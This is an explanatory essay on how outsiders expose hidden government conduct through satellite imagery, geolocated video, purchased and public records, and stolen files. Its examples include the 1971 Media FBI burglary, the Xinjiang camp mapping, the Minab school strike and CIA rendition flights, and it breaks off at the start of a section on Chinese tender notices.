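# Open-source investigation and hacked data as ways to expose government wrongdoing without insiders

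## Leaks, insiders and the ways to disclose without them

When a government's secret work has turned out to be illegal, or to contradict what officials told the public, the news has often come from an insider. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, gave reporters a large set of its files in 2013. An insider here is a person whose authorised access to a government's information or systems makes a disclosure possible. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure that an insider makes knowingly.

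There are also outside channels, which are ways to expose government conduct without a willing insider. The four main ones are satellite and ground images, records that are public or for sale, forensic examination of phones and software, and archives copied by hackers. Whether these channels can replace a leaker depends on what a leaker does besides hand over a file.

### What a leaker supplies

In September 2026, active US service members gave CBS News pictures of American bases in the Middle East that had been attacked. One service member told the network that this was "major damage to our bases that hasn't been communicated to the American public" (Vandermeersch, 2026, *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*).

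CBS got four things out of that exchange. It learned that the bases had suffered more than the public knew, which reporters would otherwise have had to guess. It got the pictures themselves. It got a strong reason to believe them, because it knew who had supplied them and that the person served in the forces concerned. It also learned why the pictures mattered. A photograph of a wrecked building at a base under attack is not evidence of wrongdoing. The complaint was about the silence afterwards, and only someone who knew what commanders had and had not told the public could make it.

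Without an insider, someone else has to supply four things: the knowledge that a secret exists, the record itself, a guarantee that the record is real (authentication), and an explanation of what it means. Outside channels are much better at supplying some of these than others.

### Traces and internal records

It matters whether a channel yields traces or internal records. A trace is a physical or digital effect of an act, such as a building, a flight or a phone call, from which an investigator infers the act. An internal record is a document or database that a government made for its own use. Images and forensic work mostly yield traces, and hacked archives consist of internal records. Purchased data can be either a trace, such as a list of phone calls, or an internal record, such as a page from a police database.

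The inquiry into the Minab school strike shows how much investigators can learn from traces. On 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes of the Iran war, an explosion at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 165 people. President Trump said that Iran was responsible, but a new video appeared to contradict him, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*. Satellite images from the company Planet had already suggested a precision strike on several buildings in the compound, according to an NPR story carried by OPB, *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). The images did not establish whose weapon it was. Then Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released footage of a missile in flight. PolitiFact reported that researchers at Bellingcat,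 an online investigation group, located the scene by comparing the trees, walls and buildings in the footage with satellite pictures, and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States has among the countries fighting in that war. By November, two legal scholars were attributing the strike to the United States in their title, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026).

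So the traces showed who fired, but they are much weaker evidence of why. The damage and footage can't establish whether the people who chose the target knew it was a school, mistook it for part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door, or worked from an old map. A target list or a chain of messages might establish that, but those are internal records.

### The burglary at Media, Pennsylvania

Outsiders were obtaining internal records before they could do so by hacking computers. William Davidon was a physics professor at Haverford College, near Philadelphia. Like many opponents of the Vietnam War, he believed that agents of the FBI, the US federal police and domestic intelligence agency, spent more time watching protesters than chasing criminals. In December 1970 he began to organise a burglary to steal records that he hoped would prove it. Two days before the break-in, Davidon talked with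 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, at the White House (Garrow, 2014, *Meet the Burglars Who Outsmarted Hoover's FBI*).

The group's eight members chose a small office in the suburb of Media. Five agents worked there, and none stayed past five o'clock. Bonnie Raines, posing as a student, arranged an interview with the senior agent and noticed that the office had no alarm. On the night of 8 March 1971, while much of the country was following the boxing match between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier, Keith Forsyth went to pick the lock and found a new lock beside it that he couldn't pick. He forced the other door with a crowbar and slowly pushed back the file cabinet behind it. Four more burglars then came in with suitcases and took every document.

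The burglars did not need an insider to tell them there was something to find, because people like them were the targets, but they lacked documents. Raines said in an NPR report, KMUW's *The Secret Burglary That Exposed J. Edgar Hoover's FBI* (2014), that they wanted to "document what many of us knew was happening." Within an hour of starting to read, they had a memo on the New Left, the student and anti-war movement, in which an agent recommended more interviews with dissenters because these would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles" and suggest that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox." Other papers were more routine but almost as damaging. The Harvard Crimson's *Stolen Reports Reveal FBI Undercover Activities* described an order from FBI director J. Edgar Hoover to discreetly investigate black student groups, a copy of a black organisation's checking account, and inquiries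 about a professor, made with the help of a college switchboard operator.

Davidon and John Raines, Bonnie's husband and a professor of religion at Temple University, photocopied fourteen memos on their departments' machines. By Garrow's account, the group mailed them to two members of Congress and to writers at three national newspapers, and four of the five recipients gave the packages to the FBI. Only Betty Medsger of the *Washington Post* wrote a story, which the paper ran on 24 March over the objections of Attorney General John Mitchell.

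The burglars were anonymous and could not vouch for the papers, but the government's response authenticated them. Mitchell asked the press to hold back because publication could endanger people engaged in investigations, an argument that would make little sense if the papers were forged. Within two days of the *Post*'s story, The Harvard Crimson reported that the FBI had confirmed they were authentic.

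It took far longer to learn what the files meant. One sheet bore the word COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program." The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study for Frank Church's Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, called it "a word unknown outside the Bureau." A year passed before an outsider asked about it. Patrick Eddington writes that in March 1972 Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC News, saw the phrase "COINTELPRO—New Left" on a routing slip in a Senate office. Stern requested the documents that would explain it, was repeatedly refused, and sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law on access to federal records. Judge Parker heard the case, *Stern v. Richardson* (1973), and Stern got his documents. NBC broadcast his report that December, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1973*.

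By then COINTELPRO had been officially over for more than two years. The FBI ended it on 27 April 1971, seven weeks after the burglary, citing "security reasons." Medsger, who later read the Bureau's 34,000-page file on the break-in, describes in MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO* (2019) the panic at headquarters when one of her stories quoted from the packet that held the telltale sheet. Fear of what outsiders might work out was apparently enough to end the program. But the order still allowed further actions in "exceptional circumstances," and the Church Committee found three.

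The committee's staff reconstructed five programmes that ran from 1956 to 1971 and targeted communists, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black organisations and the New Left. Headquarters had approved 2,370 actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, asked employers to sack people and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. The programme against "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" covered the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's nonviolent organisation.

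The burglary's importance is easy to overstate. Congress declined to investigate in April 1971. It strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in 1974, which Medsger considers the burglary's most important result, but both houses opened inquiries only in January 1975, weeks after Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* had used government sources to reveal illegal domestic spying by the CIA. The Senate staff worked from more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and the sworn testimony of agents who had run the programmes. Insiders, some of them under compulsion, explained much of what the stolen files left unclear.

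Still, the burglars revealed the name COINTELPRO, which no insider had done in fifteen years. Many FBI employees must have handled its paperwork, since the programme against black organisations alone had grown to 41 field offices by 1968. The Church Committee concluded that many illegal or abusive domestic operations stopped only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. Hundreds of agents looked for the burglars but never found them. Most of the burglars came forward in 2014.

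### How much of an insider is left

The senior FBI agent who let Bonnie Raines look round his office unintentionally helped the Media burglars. Disclosure "without insiders" is a matter of degree, because outside channels differ considerably in how much they rely on people who work for the government.

At one end no official takes part at all. The images and footage from Minab came from a satellite company and an Iranian news agency, and the analysis from private researchers. (The agency was semi-official, and Iran had every reason to want the footage seen. An interested party is not an insider of the government under suspicion, but its material needs checking all the same.)

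Officials can also give something away by accident, as the agent at Media did. Sometimes carelessness exposes the records themselves. In *The Public Interest Hack*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman describes how Bev Harris, a Seattle resident worried about the voting machines her county had bought from Diebold, searched online for experts in 2002 and found the company's source code, passwords and internal mailing lists. Diebold was a contractor rather than a government office, but carelessness can expose government records in the same way.

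A clerk who sells data is harder to classify. In Russia, people with access to phone, passport and travel databases sell entries to strangers, and journalists have been among the buyers. Strictly speaking, the clerk is an insider and the sale is a leak. The trade still fits, a little uneasily, among the outside channels because the clerk wants money, has no wish to expose anything, and may never learn what the entry proved.

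A supposed hacker may secretly be an employee. An employee who copies files and releases them as a hacker misleads investigators. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the National Security Agency's hacking tools in 2016, some observers suspected that someone at the agency had taken them. Such suspicions are hard to confirm or rule out from outside. Coleman uses the term "public interest hacks" for break-ins that hackers advertise and carry out to release documents of political consequence, and four of the nineteen in her table have no known author. States also pose as independent hackers. A security researcher joked that hackers used to be teenagers and are now "nation-states pretending to be teens," as quoted in the introduction to an issue of the magazine Limn (2017).

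At the far end stands the willing leaker, like the service members who went to CBS.

### Two claims about a government with fewer people in it

Every one of these cases except the first involved, or may have involved, a government employee or contractor, so automating government work matters for outside channels as well as for leaks. An agency that runs on paper and staff needs people to draft its orders, approve them, carry them out and file the results, and each of those people sees part of what it does. If software did most of that work, fewer people would see what the state does, and there would be fewer who could leak, sell an entry from a database or show a friendly student round the office. Having many insiders doesn't guarantee a leak, since a large number of them, across 41 field offices, kept COINTELPRO secret for fifteen years. But a secret is surely safer when hardly anyone has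 seen it.

Two claims follow, and they point in opposite directions.

The substitution claim is that outside channels can make up for a fall in the number of people able to leak. If so, a government that automated its offices could still be exposed, because satellites, data markets, forensic laboratories and hackers would reveal what its employees no longer could.

The closure claim is that a state run largely by AI, which would no longer need many clerks, could also block outside investigators by guarding its archives more closely, stopping the trade in its data and restricting the images they rely on.

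Medsger's view gives some support to the second claim. She told MuckRock that burgling an FBI office would be much harder now, that technology has multiplied files while making them harder to reach, and that people like Snowden therefore still matter a great deal. She was speaking in 2019 about locks, badges and monitored telephones, in offices still staffed by people. Both claims could also be true, since outside channels could make up for missing leakers for some years and then begin to close.

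## What satellite images and geolocated video can show

Investigators need less help from officials with images than with any other outside channel. A government can lock its archive and vet its clerks, but it has to build a large prison in the open, where a satellite several hundred kilometres up can photograph it. How much the photograph proves depends partly on the camera and partly on how far the claim goes beyond what the camera recorded.

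### Resolution, timing and radar

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. It is about 10 metres for the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, about 3 metres for most of Planet's roughly 200 satellites, and about 30 centimetres for the sharpest commercial satellites. An object has to span several pixels to be identifiable, so dividing its width by the resolution shows roughly whether an image is sharp enough to identify it.

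| Object and rough length | Pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 3 m | Pixels at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person seen from above, 0.5 m | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Car, 4.5 m | 0.45 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Large military aircraft, 45 m | 4.5 | 15 | 150 |
| One side of a walled compound, 300 m | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |

At a resolution of 10 metres, an analyst can recognise a runway, a big warehouse, a new clearing in a forest or the scar of a large fire, but single houses blur together. At 3 metres, the analyst can distinguish most buildings, see the outline of a large aircraft and follow the growth of a construction site from week to week, though a lorry is only a speck. At 30 centimetres, the analyst can tell a car from a lorry, see a hole in a roof, and pick out guard towers and fences, often by their shadows, but a person is still only a pixel or two.

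Many investigations don't need the sharpest picture. According to a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), editors at a small newsroom in Botswana took pay cuts to buy one commercial satellite image of the president's private lodge, and later revealed building work there at the state's expense. Laura Kurtzberg, a former imagery company employee, says in the guide that no newsroom should have to pay for such a picture today, because free satellite images show large buildings well and the image's date hardly mattered in this case.

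When the date does matter, so does revisit time, the interval before a satellite can photograph the same place again. Sentinel-2 returns every five or six days, and Planet's satellites photograph most of the Earth's land daily. Vantor has only ten satellites, but they can resolve an object the size of a cutting board. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, they can revisit a high-priority spot 15 times a day but can't cover the globe as Planet's do. Investigators therefore tend to find a site in the frequent, blurrier pictures and then ask for a sharp one.

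Two images of a place taken at different times are usually more useful than one, because they can show that something changed between those dates. The *Financial Times*, in an example that GIJN cites, compared images of 2,323 Chinese mosques from 2018 and 2023 and found that the authorities had altered or removed Arabic-style features on 74% of them.

These are all optical images, which record reflected sunlight, so they can't show the ground in darkness or through cloud or smoke. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send their own microwave pulses down at an angle and record the echoes. The satellite moves between pulses, so a computer can combine the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which is why the technique is called synthetic aperture radar. The images look odd to an untrained eye, with bright metal and black water. To find damage, an analyst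 compares the echoes from one spot before and after an attack. A standing building returns much the same signal on each pass, and a collapse changes it. Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar data in this way to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article on imagery in the Iran war. New construction can also change an echo, so such a map is best treated as a list of places to examine.

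Governments know they can be photographed, and some use decoys. Scientific American describes inflatable tanks in Ukraine and Russia, and exact silhouettes of bombers that Russia painted on its own runways. The painted bombers cast no shadows, but an analyst might not notice this in an image with a resolution of 3 metres per pixel.

### Finding where a video was filmed

Satellites rarely capture the moment a missile lands. Someone with a phone may film it, but investigators then have to prove where that person was standing. They do this by geolocation, matching features in the footage to maps, satellite images or other photographs.

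The investigator starts with fixed features that are unlikely to appear in the same arrangement elsewhere, such as a sign, the line of a wall, a row of pylons or the shape of a roof. The caption, the language on the sign or the terrain narrows the search to a town or district. The investigator then searches satellite images of that area for a place where the same features appear in the same order and at plausible distances.

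Investigators can work out where a camera was from how objects line up in the image. If a pylon appears exactly in front of the corner of a building, the camera was somewhere on the straight line that runs through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. A useful test of this result is to look for something that should be visible from that spot but doesn't appear in the image.

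For the footage from Minab, for example, OPB reported that NPR placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street from the school compound, and that the sign at the entrance to a clinic matched what was known of the site. The Associated Press, in Newsday, matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in the footage to a satellite image.

Geolocating a video doesn't show when it was filmed, and a correctly located video may be ten years old. Shadows give a rough time of day. Investigators can narrow the date to the period between two satellite passes by comparing the images with the damage visible in, or missing from, the video.

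Geolocation also catches some forgeries. NPR's reporters thought the Minab video was authentic partly because AI-generated clips from the war typically lacked the details of a specific place, unless they showed a famous landmark, and often got the physics wrong. These checks can catch a careless forger, but someone who started with a real photograph of the street could probably pass them, so satellite images of the damage are useful too.

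### Mapping the camps in Xinjiang

In mid-2018 Megha Rajagopalan, a BuzzFeed News reporter whose visa China had declined to renew, met the architect Alison Killing at a workshop. China was then detaining Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, a million people by credible estimates, in its far-western region of Xinjiang. Researchers believed there were about 1,200 camps but had found only a few dozen. Rajagopalan and Killing, later joined by the developer Christo Buschek, set out to find the rest from abroad.

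They got their lead from censorship on the maps of the Chinese company Baidu. Killing had read that Baidu sometimes painted chimneys and factories out of its street-level photographs, and wondered whether it hid camps too. Killing explains in *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers* that there were no street-level photographs near the known camps. But when she zoomed in on the satellite view of one, a plain light grey tile covered it, and when she zoomed in further the tile vanished.

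BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) reports that the team doubted the grey tile was a loading fault, because Baidu's ordinary blank tiles were darker and had a watermark. They checked six camps whose locations were already public, and five had the grey tile. A visitor had said the sixth was closed, which might have explained the exception, but the team later noticed that Baidu didn't mask city centres at all.

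Xinjiang had five million masked tiles. They hid military bases, power plants, mines and solar farms as well as prisons, so a mask was a reason to look but not evidence of a camp. Camps need electricity, water, and access for heavy construction machinery and commuting guards, so the team narrowed the search to land near towns and main roads, which left about 50,000 locations. Killing checked the first 10,000 in a week, and by then knew that a typical site was an industrial estate on the edge of a town. Nearly every county seemed to have at least one new camp, so not finding one in a county was a reason to keep searching there.

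At each location, the team compared the masked spot with unmasked images from Google Earth, Sentinel and Planet. Some of the high-resolution public images dated from 2006. Planet supplied newer ones and used a satellite to photograph places that had no high-resolution images since then. In one county, the new image showed that the detention centre on other researchers' lists was gone and that a new prison stood just outside town.

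Killing used the known camps as a reference for identifying others. They had high perimeter walls, guard towers, and barbed-wire fences that divided the courtyards into pens and corridors. Ground-level photographs of several sites confirmed that Killing was reading the shapes correctly. Pictures taken during construction were especially useful because the buildings had no roofs yet, so the layout of the rooms was visible. BuzzFeed News' *Built To Last* (2020) follows one compound near the town of Shufu through 2019. In March the site was farmland. By August it had a wall nearly six metres high with guard towers, and by October it also had two rows of barbed wire, visible from their shadow. The team estimated that the compound could hold about 10,500 people.

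The researchers listed 428 sites with the hallmarks of prisons or detention centres. They believed that 315 were in use for the current campaign, of which 268 were new compounds and 47 were older detention centres. Of the other 113, they judged that 63 were prisons from before the campaign, 39 had probably closed and 11 had certainly closed. They left out 14 locations that other researchers had proposed, because the satellite evidence was weak.

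The team disclosed that the evidence was stronger for some of the 268 new compounds than for others. Government procurement documents, academic research or other sources supported 92 of them, and journalists had visited 19 of those. The only evidence for the other 176 was satellite images. Guard towers were visible at 121 compounds.

The Chinese government described the camps as vocational schools, and in December 2019 the region's governor, Shohrat Zakir, told reporters that the trainees "have all graduated". Workers were then finishing the compound at Shufu, a walled enclosure for ten thousand people. It's hard to see why a government that had just released everyone would build it. China's consulate in New York, which had a list of the coordinates, replied that it was a "groundless lie" that a million Uyghurs had been detained. BuzzFeed News doesn't report that the consulate disputed any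 particular site.

The method would miss camps in city centres, where Baidu used no masks, and camps in converted schools without towers or pens. A bigger problem, which the team acknowledged, is that camps and ordinary prisons look alike from above. The scandal in Xinjiang was detention without charge, and no image can show whether a court has convicted the people inside a building. Rajagopalan supplied some of the missing evidence by interviewing 28 former detainees, and earlier leaks had described orders to prevent escapes. Hacked police files later added records from inside the system.

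### The school at Minab

Satellite images and video were both essential to the inquiry into the bombed school at Minab. The satellite images showed damage to seven buildings, including a clinic, and pointed to a precision strike, but they did not indicate who had carried it out. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran aboard Air Force One on 7 March, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said the matter was under investigation. The next day Bellingcat, known for tracing the launcher that shot down flight MH17 over Ukraine, authenticated the missile footage.

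To identify the missile, Bellingcat's researchers compared the footage with an earlier video of a Tomahawk flying over Tehran, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the missile didn't look like any known Iranian cruise missile. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had published a photograph of the destroyer USS Spruance firing a Tomahawk on the day of the strike, and Newsday noted that the ship's carrier group was within range of the school.

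But the video shows a Tomahawk hitting a different building in the compound, so the claim that the same kind of missile destroyed the school is an inference, though a strong one, from the timing and the pattern of damage. Missile fragments might have confirmed it. Iranian state media posted photographs of some, and the *New York Times* matched a motor part and a circuit board to Tomahawk remains from Yemen in an online archive. But nobody could confirm where the Iranians had collected the fragments. Open Source Munitions Portal, which keeps the archive, repeats this caveat in *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*.

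Hegseth dismissed the open-source work, saying that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen", but his own department was already reaching the same conclusion. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data and had meant to hit the Iranian base next to the school. This account came from US officials and people briefed on the inquiry. Within days of outsiders establishing that the missile was American, insiders had explained why it hit a school.

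After insiders had described the mistake, old satellite images showed how avoidable it was. In images from 2013, the school and the base form one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Anyone who looked at a picture less than ten years old could have seen the change. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter in which senators cited press reports that an American analyst had noted the change in 2019, something the public images couldn't have revealed.

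Official acknowledgement has been much slower. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the investigation was nearly over and that it was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Stewart and Zengerle (2026), of Reuters, noted that the Pentagon had still not acknowledged any preliminary findings. Yet investigators had delivered their findings to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay arose because failures going back years needed further investigation. Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", and late that month that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States had carried out the attack.

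In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The latest news of the Pentagon's own report dates from 15 October 2026. Crust News, a small outlet relaying Bloomberg, reported in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon's report reportedly blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported the plan to withhold it.

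Some basic facts are still unsettled. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, while the senators' letter gives at least 175. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no complete list of the dead and no firm count of missiles, and attributed these gaps to the Pentagon's silence and Iran's political use of the attack.

### Checking an enemy's pictures

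Iran also had a motive to publicise the damage its strikes did to American bases, and it had satellite images it could use to do so. The resulting count of the damage is a useful test of whether investigators can get reliable evidence from an untrustworthy source.

The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. At the US government's request, the American commercial satellite company Planet was withholding images taken after 8 March, so the reporters instead used 128 images that Iranian state-affiliated media had posted online.

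The reporters first geolocated each image to confirm that it showed the base named in its caption. Then they looked for the same damage in Sentinel-2 images, using several of the wavelength bands the satellite records, and in Planet's sharper images where available. Sentinel-2's 10-metre resolution is too coarse to show a hole in a roof, but it can show that something large changed at the right spot between two dates, and a forger in Tehran would have no way to make that change appear. This check confirmed 109 images. The reporters excluded the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and found no sign of manipulation in any. Two outside analysts then reviewed the work.

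The reporters also chose rules that would keep the total low. Where they had no sharp independent image, they counted one damaged structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. They left out oil refineries and equipment belonging to America's allies. In a separate search of Planet's images, they found ten damaged structures that Iran hadn't published pictures of. The total is therefore a minimum. The BBC has since reported damage at 20 US facilities, according to Ara's *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States*.

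The meaning of the damage is less clear. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian images, told the Washington Post that the attacks were precise and that there were "no random craters indicating misses". The lack of such craters is weaker evidence of precision than it sounds, because Iran chose which images to release and had no reason to publish its misses. Checking the images for forgery does not correct for this selection. Cancian also said that American crews might have let some missiles through to save interceptors, or made empty bases look occupied. A Central Command spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but declined to give specifics. The claims that the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain had moved to Florida and that troops might never return to the region's bases in large numbers came from US officials, most of them anonymous, rather than from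 the images.

### Tunnels and silos in China

Two open-source attempts to measure China's nuclear forces, made ten years apart, show that the same kind of image can support a bad conclusion or a good one.

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, and his students completed a long study of the tunnels that China's missile force had dug. They had spent about three years examining satellite images, Chinese military journals, online posts and television programmes. Chinese state media had already reported some 5,000 kilometres of tunnels, and the study suggested that a network of that size might conceal as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most estimates at the time were no higher than a few hundred.

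The tunnels were real, but they didn't show how many warheads China had. A satellite can photograph a tunnel's entrance and the excavated earth outside, but not what is inside, which might be missiles, decoys, fuel, command posts or nothing. A country with few missiles also has a strong reason to dig long tunnels, because it needs every missile to survive a first strike. The estimate of 3,000 warheads also had little independent support. Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced claims of a very large arsenal to internet posts from the 1990s with no reliable source behind them. Other critics pointed out that each warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that China was thought to have made enough for only a fraction of that number. In 2020, nine years later, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s.

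In June 2021 Lewis, who later examined the Minab video, and his colleague Decker Eveleth used Planet's images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of China's Gansu province. A few weeks later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, found a second field of more than 100 near Hami, in Xinjiang. Inflatable domes hid the holes, but the analysts recognised the silos because the domes stood about three kilometres apart in a grid and looked like those they had seen over silos at a Chinese missile training area. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of America's nuclear weapons, all but confirmed the second discovery on Twitter. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing in Good Authority, suggested that the command had probably known for some time and could now say so without exposing its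 own satellites.

The silo analysts made a smaller claim than Karber, and they supported it without a source inside China or images much better than the task required. They counted objects visible in the pictures and compared them with objects of a known type, much as Killing did with camps. They also published the locations, so anyone with access to the images could check the count and watch the sites develop. If the domes had covered wind turbines, a few more months of pictures would have shown it, but later pictures of tunnel mouths could not have disproved Karber's number.

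Even so, analysts can't tell how many missiles China has by counting silos. James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert, raised the possibility of a "shell game", in which China would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them. If so, Beijing may have wanted the fields to be seen. In its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted at least 300 new silos across three fields and said that China had loaded missiles into at least some of them, but didn't say how many.

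## Public and purchased records as evidence

Airlines, phone companies, vehicle registries and procurement offices keep records for their own routine purposes, and some of these records are public or for sale. They can show things a satellite image can't, such as who bought an airline ticket or which number an officer called on the night of an attack. Most entries mean little alone, but they become evidence when an investigator finds two that share a name, number, time or place.

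### How records are joined

Suppose that 1,500 people flew from Moscow to a Siberian city over two days, and that 400 people flew back to Moscow from a neighbouring city a week later. Neither passenger list alone is enough to identify a suspect, but perhaps only five names appear on both. If one of those five also took flights that match a politician's earlier trips, the investigator has a reason to look into that person.

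How much a match proves depends partly on how many people the investigator searched. A search through several million people would be expected to turn up a few one-in-a-million coincidences, so a match that would be striking if the investigator had checked only one person is close to worthless. Repeated matches on separate trips are much harder to explain by chance, but they don't show why the person travelled. A reporter who covered the politician's campaign would match just as well as an assassin.

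Numbers are usually better than names for linking records, because many people may share a name but a passport number, phone number or aircraft registration ("tail number") belongs to one holder at a time. Company registers list owners, directors and addresses, which can connect two firms that claim to be unrelated. Government tenders, which invite companies to bid for public work, usually give a location and a specification.

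Aircraft carry transponders that broadcast an identifying code and often a position, and hobbyists with cheap receivers pass the signals to public websites. Large ships on international voyages have to carry a similar system. A crew can enter a false position or switch the system off, but if the signal disappears, the track shows where it stopped and resumed, so investigators know which stretch of sea to search in satellite images. An owner can repaint a ship's name and change its flag, but the ship keeps its International Maritime Organization number.

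Mobile networks log which mast handled each call or data connection. These records may locate a phone to within a few streets in a city, but only to within several kilometres in the countryside. Companies also collect location data through phone apps and sell it. They usually replace the owner's name with a random code, but the phone's location at night often reveals who owns it.

### The CIA's rendition flights

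After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA seized terrorism suspects abroad and, with no court involved, flew them to foreign jails or its own secret prisons. It called these transfers renditions. It mostly used civilian planes, which have tail numbers, registered owners and flight plans.

Insiders did much to start the inquiry. In November 2005 Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* reported, citing American and foreign officials, that the CIA was holding prisoners in eastern Europe, and Human Rights Watch then named Poland and Romania. Dick Marty, a Swiss politician, investigated for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2006). He could not compel anyone to hand over documents, so he began with lists of suspicious aircraft that journalists and campaigners had compiled from public websites, planespotters' observations and former prisoners' testimony.

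The registered owners of the rendition planes were companies that existed only on paper. *Tracking rendition aircraft as a way to understand CIA secret detention* (Raphael, Black and colleagues, 2015) describes how the CIA regularly dissolved these companies and "sold" the planes to other shell companies, often with new tail numbers. Marty's team asked Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, about 55 tail numbers and received records for 36 aircraft, covering 2,545 flights.

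A flight record doesn't show who was on board. Michael Scheuer, who had designed the rendition programme in the 1990s, told Marty's team that he would bet 98% of CIA flights carried supplies. Marty therefore compared the records with what former prisoners said had happened to them. Khaled El-Masri, who lived in Germany, and Binyam Mohamed, who was still at Guantánamo Bay, did not know of each other. The records indicated that the same plane had carried both within 48 hours, on one twelve-day tour in January 2004.

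On the same tour, the plane, a Boeing 737 with the tail number N313P, flew from Kabul to Timisoara in Romania, landed at 11.51 at night and left 72 minutes later for the Spanish island of Majorca. It didn't need to stop for fuel, because Majorca was just over seven hours from Kabul and the plane had flown for nearly eight hours without a stop earlier in the tour. Marty concluded that it had most likely delivered one or more prisoners. He added that this was not formal evidence of a prison, and he couldn't have located the building from the flight data. Journalists from the Associated Press and German television found the prison in a Bucharest basement in 2011, with help from former US intelligence officials.

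The CIA's contractors also disguised some flights by filing plans for airports where the plane never landed. In December 2002, a plane bound for Szymany, a small airfield near the Polish prison, had a flight plan from Dubai to Vienna. Such plans left gaps in the records, with planes taking off from airports where they had apparently never arrived. Once investigators understood this, they treated a false plan as a reason to examine a flight more closely. The Rendition Project's *Flight Database (methodology)*, from the British academics who collated the data, sets a stricter test for labelling a trip a rendition. The trip must include a flight between two countries on the same day as a known prisoner transfer between them. The academics then look for corroboration in the timing, the airports, the invoices and the crew's hotel records.

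Investigators found the best records by luck. In 2011 the legal charity Reprieve came across an American lawsuit between two aviation companies, Richmor and SportsFlight, whose court files contained invoices and contracts from the CIA's rendition programme. Using these and further papers they led to, investigators identified more than 60 aircraft, only ten of which earlier inquiries had examined. Reference numbers on the invoices tied individual trips to a contract with the CIA. By 2019 The Rendition Project's *The Renditions* documented 121 prisoner transfers on 62 trips. In July 2014 the European Court of Human Rights accepted two prisoners' accounts of secret detention in Poland as established beyond reasonable doubt. According to Raphael and colleagues, who had worked on the flight data, the judgments showed the influence of that work.

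At least one important source was hidden. The Rendition Project's *Investigative Journalists* notes that the reporter Stephen Grey listed more than 800 flights in his book *Ghost Plane* without explaining where he got the flight plans. According to Time's *Inside the CIA's Secret Prisons Program*, someone in the aviation industry had faxed long flight logs to Grey's home in London. That person had private access to the logs and wanted to help, but wasn't a government insider. Grey got the rest from flight-tracking websites, which showed the CIA's planes because the agency hadn't asked them not to.

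### Chinese tender notices

Local governments in Xinjiang began advertising for builders to work on re-education centres more than a year before a Chinese official told a United Nations committee, in August 2018, that there were no such centres there.

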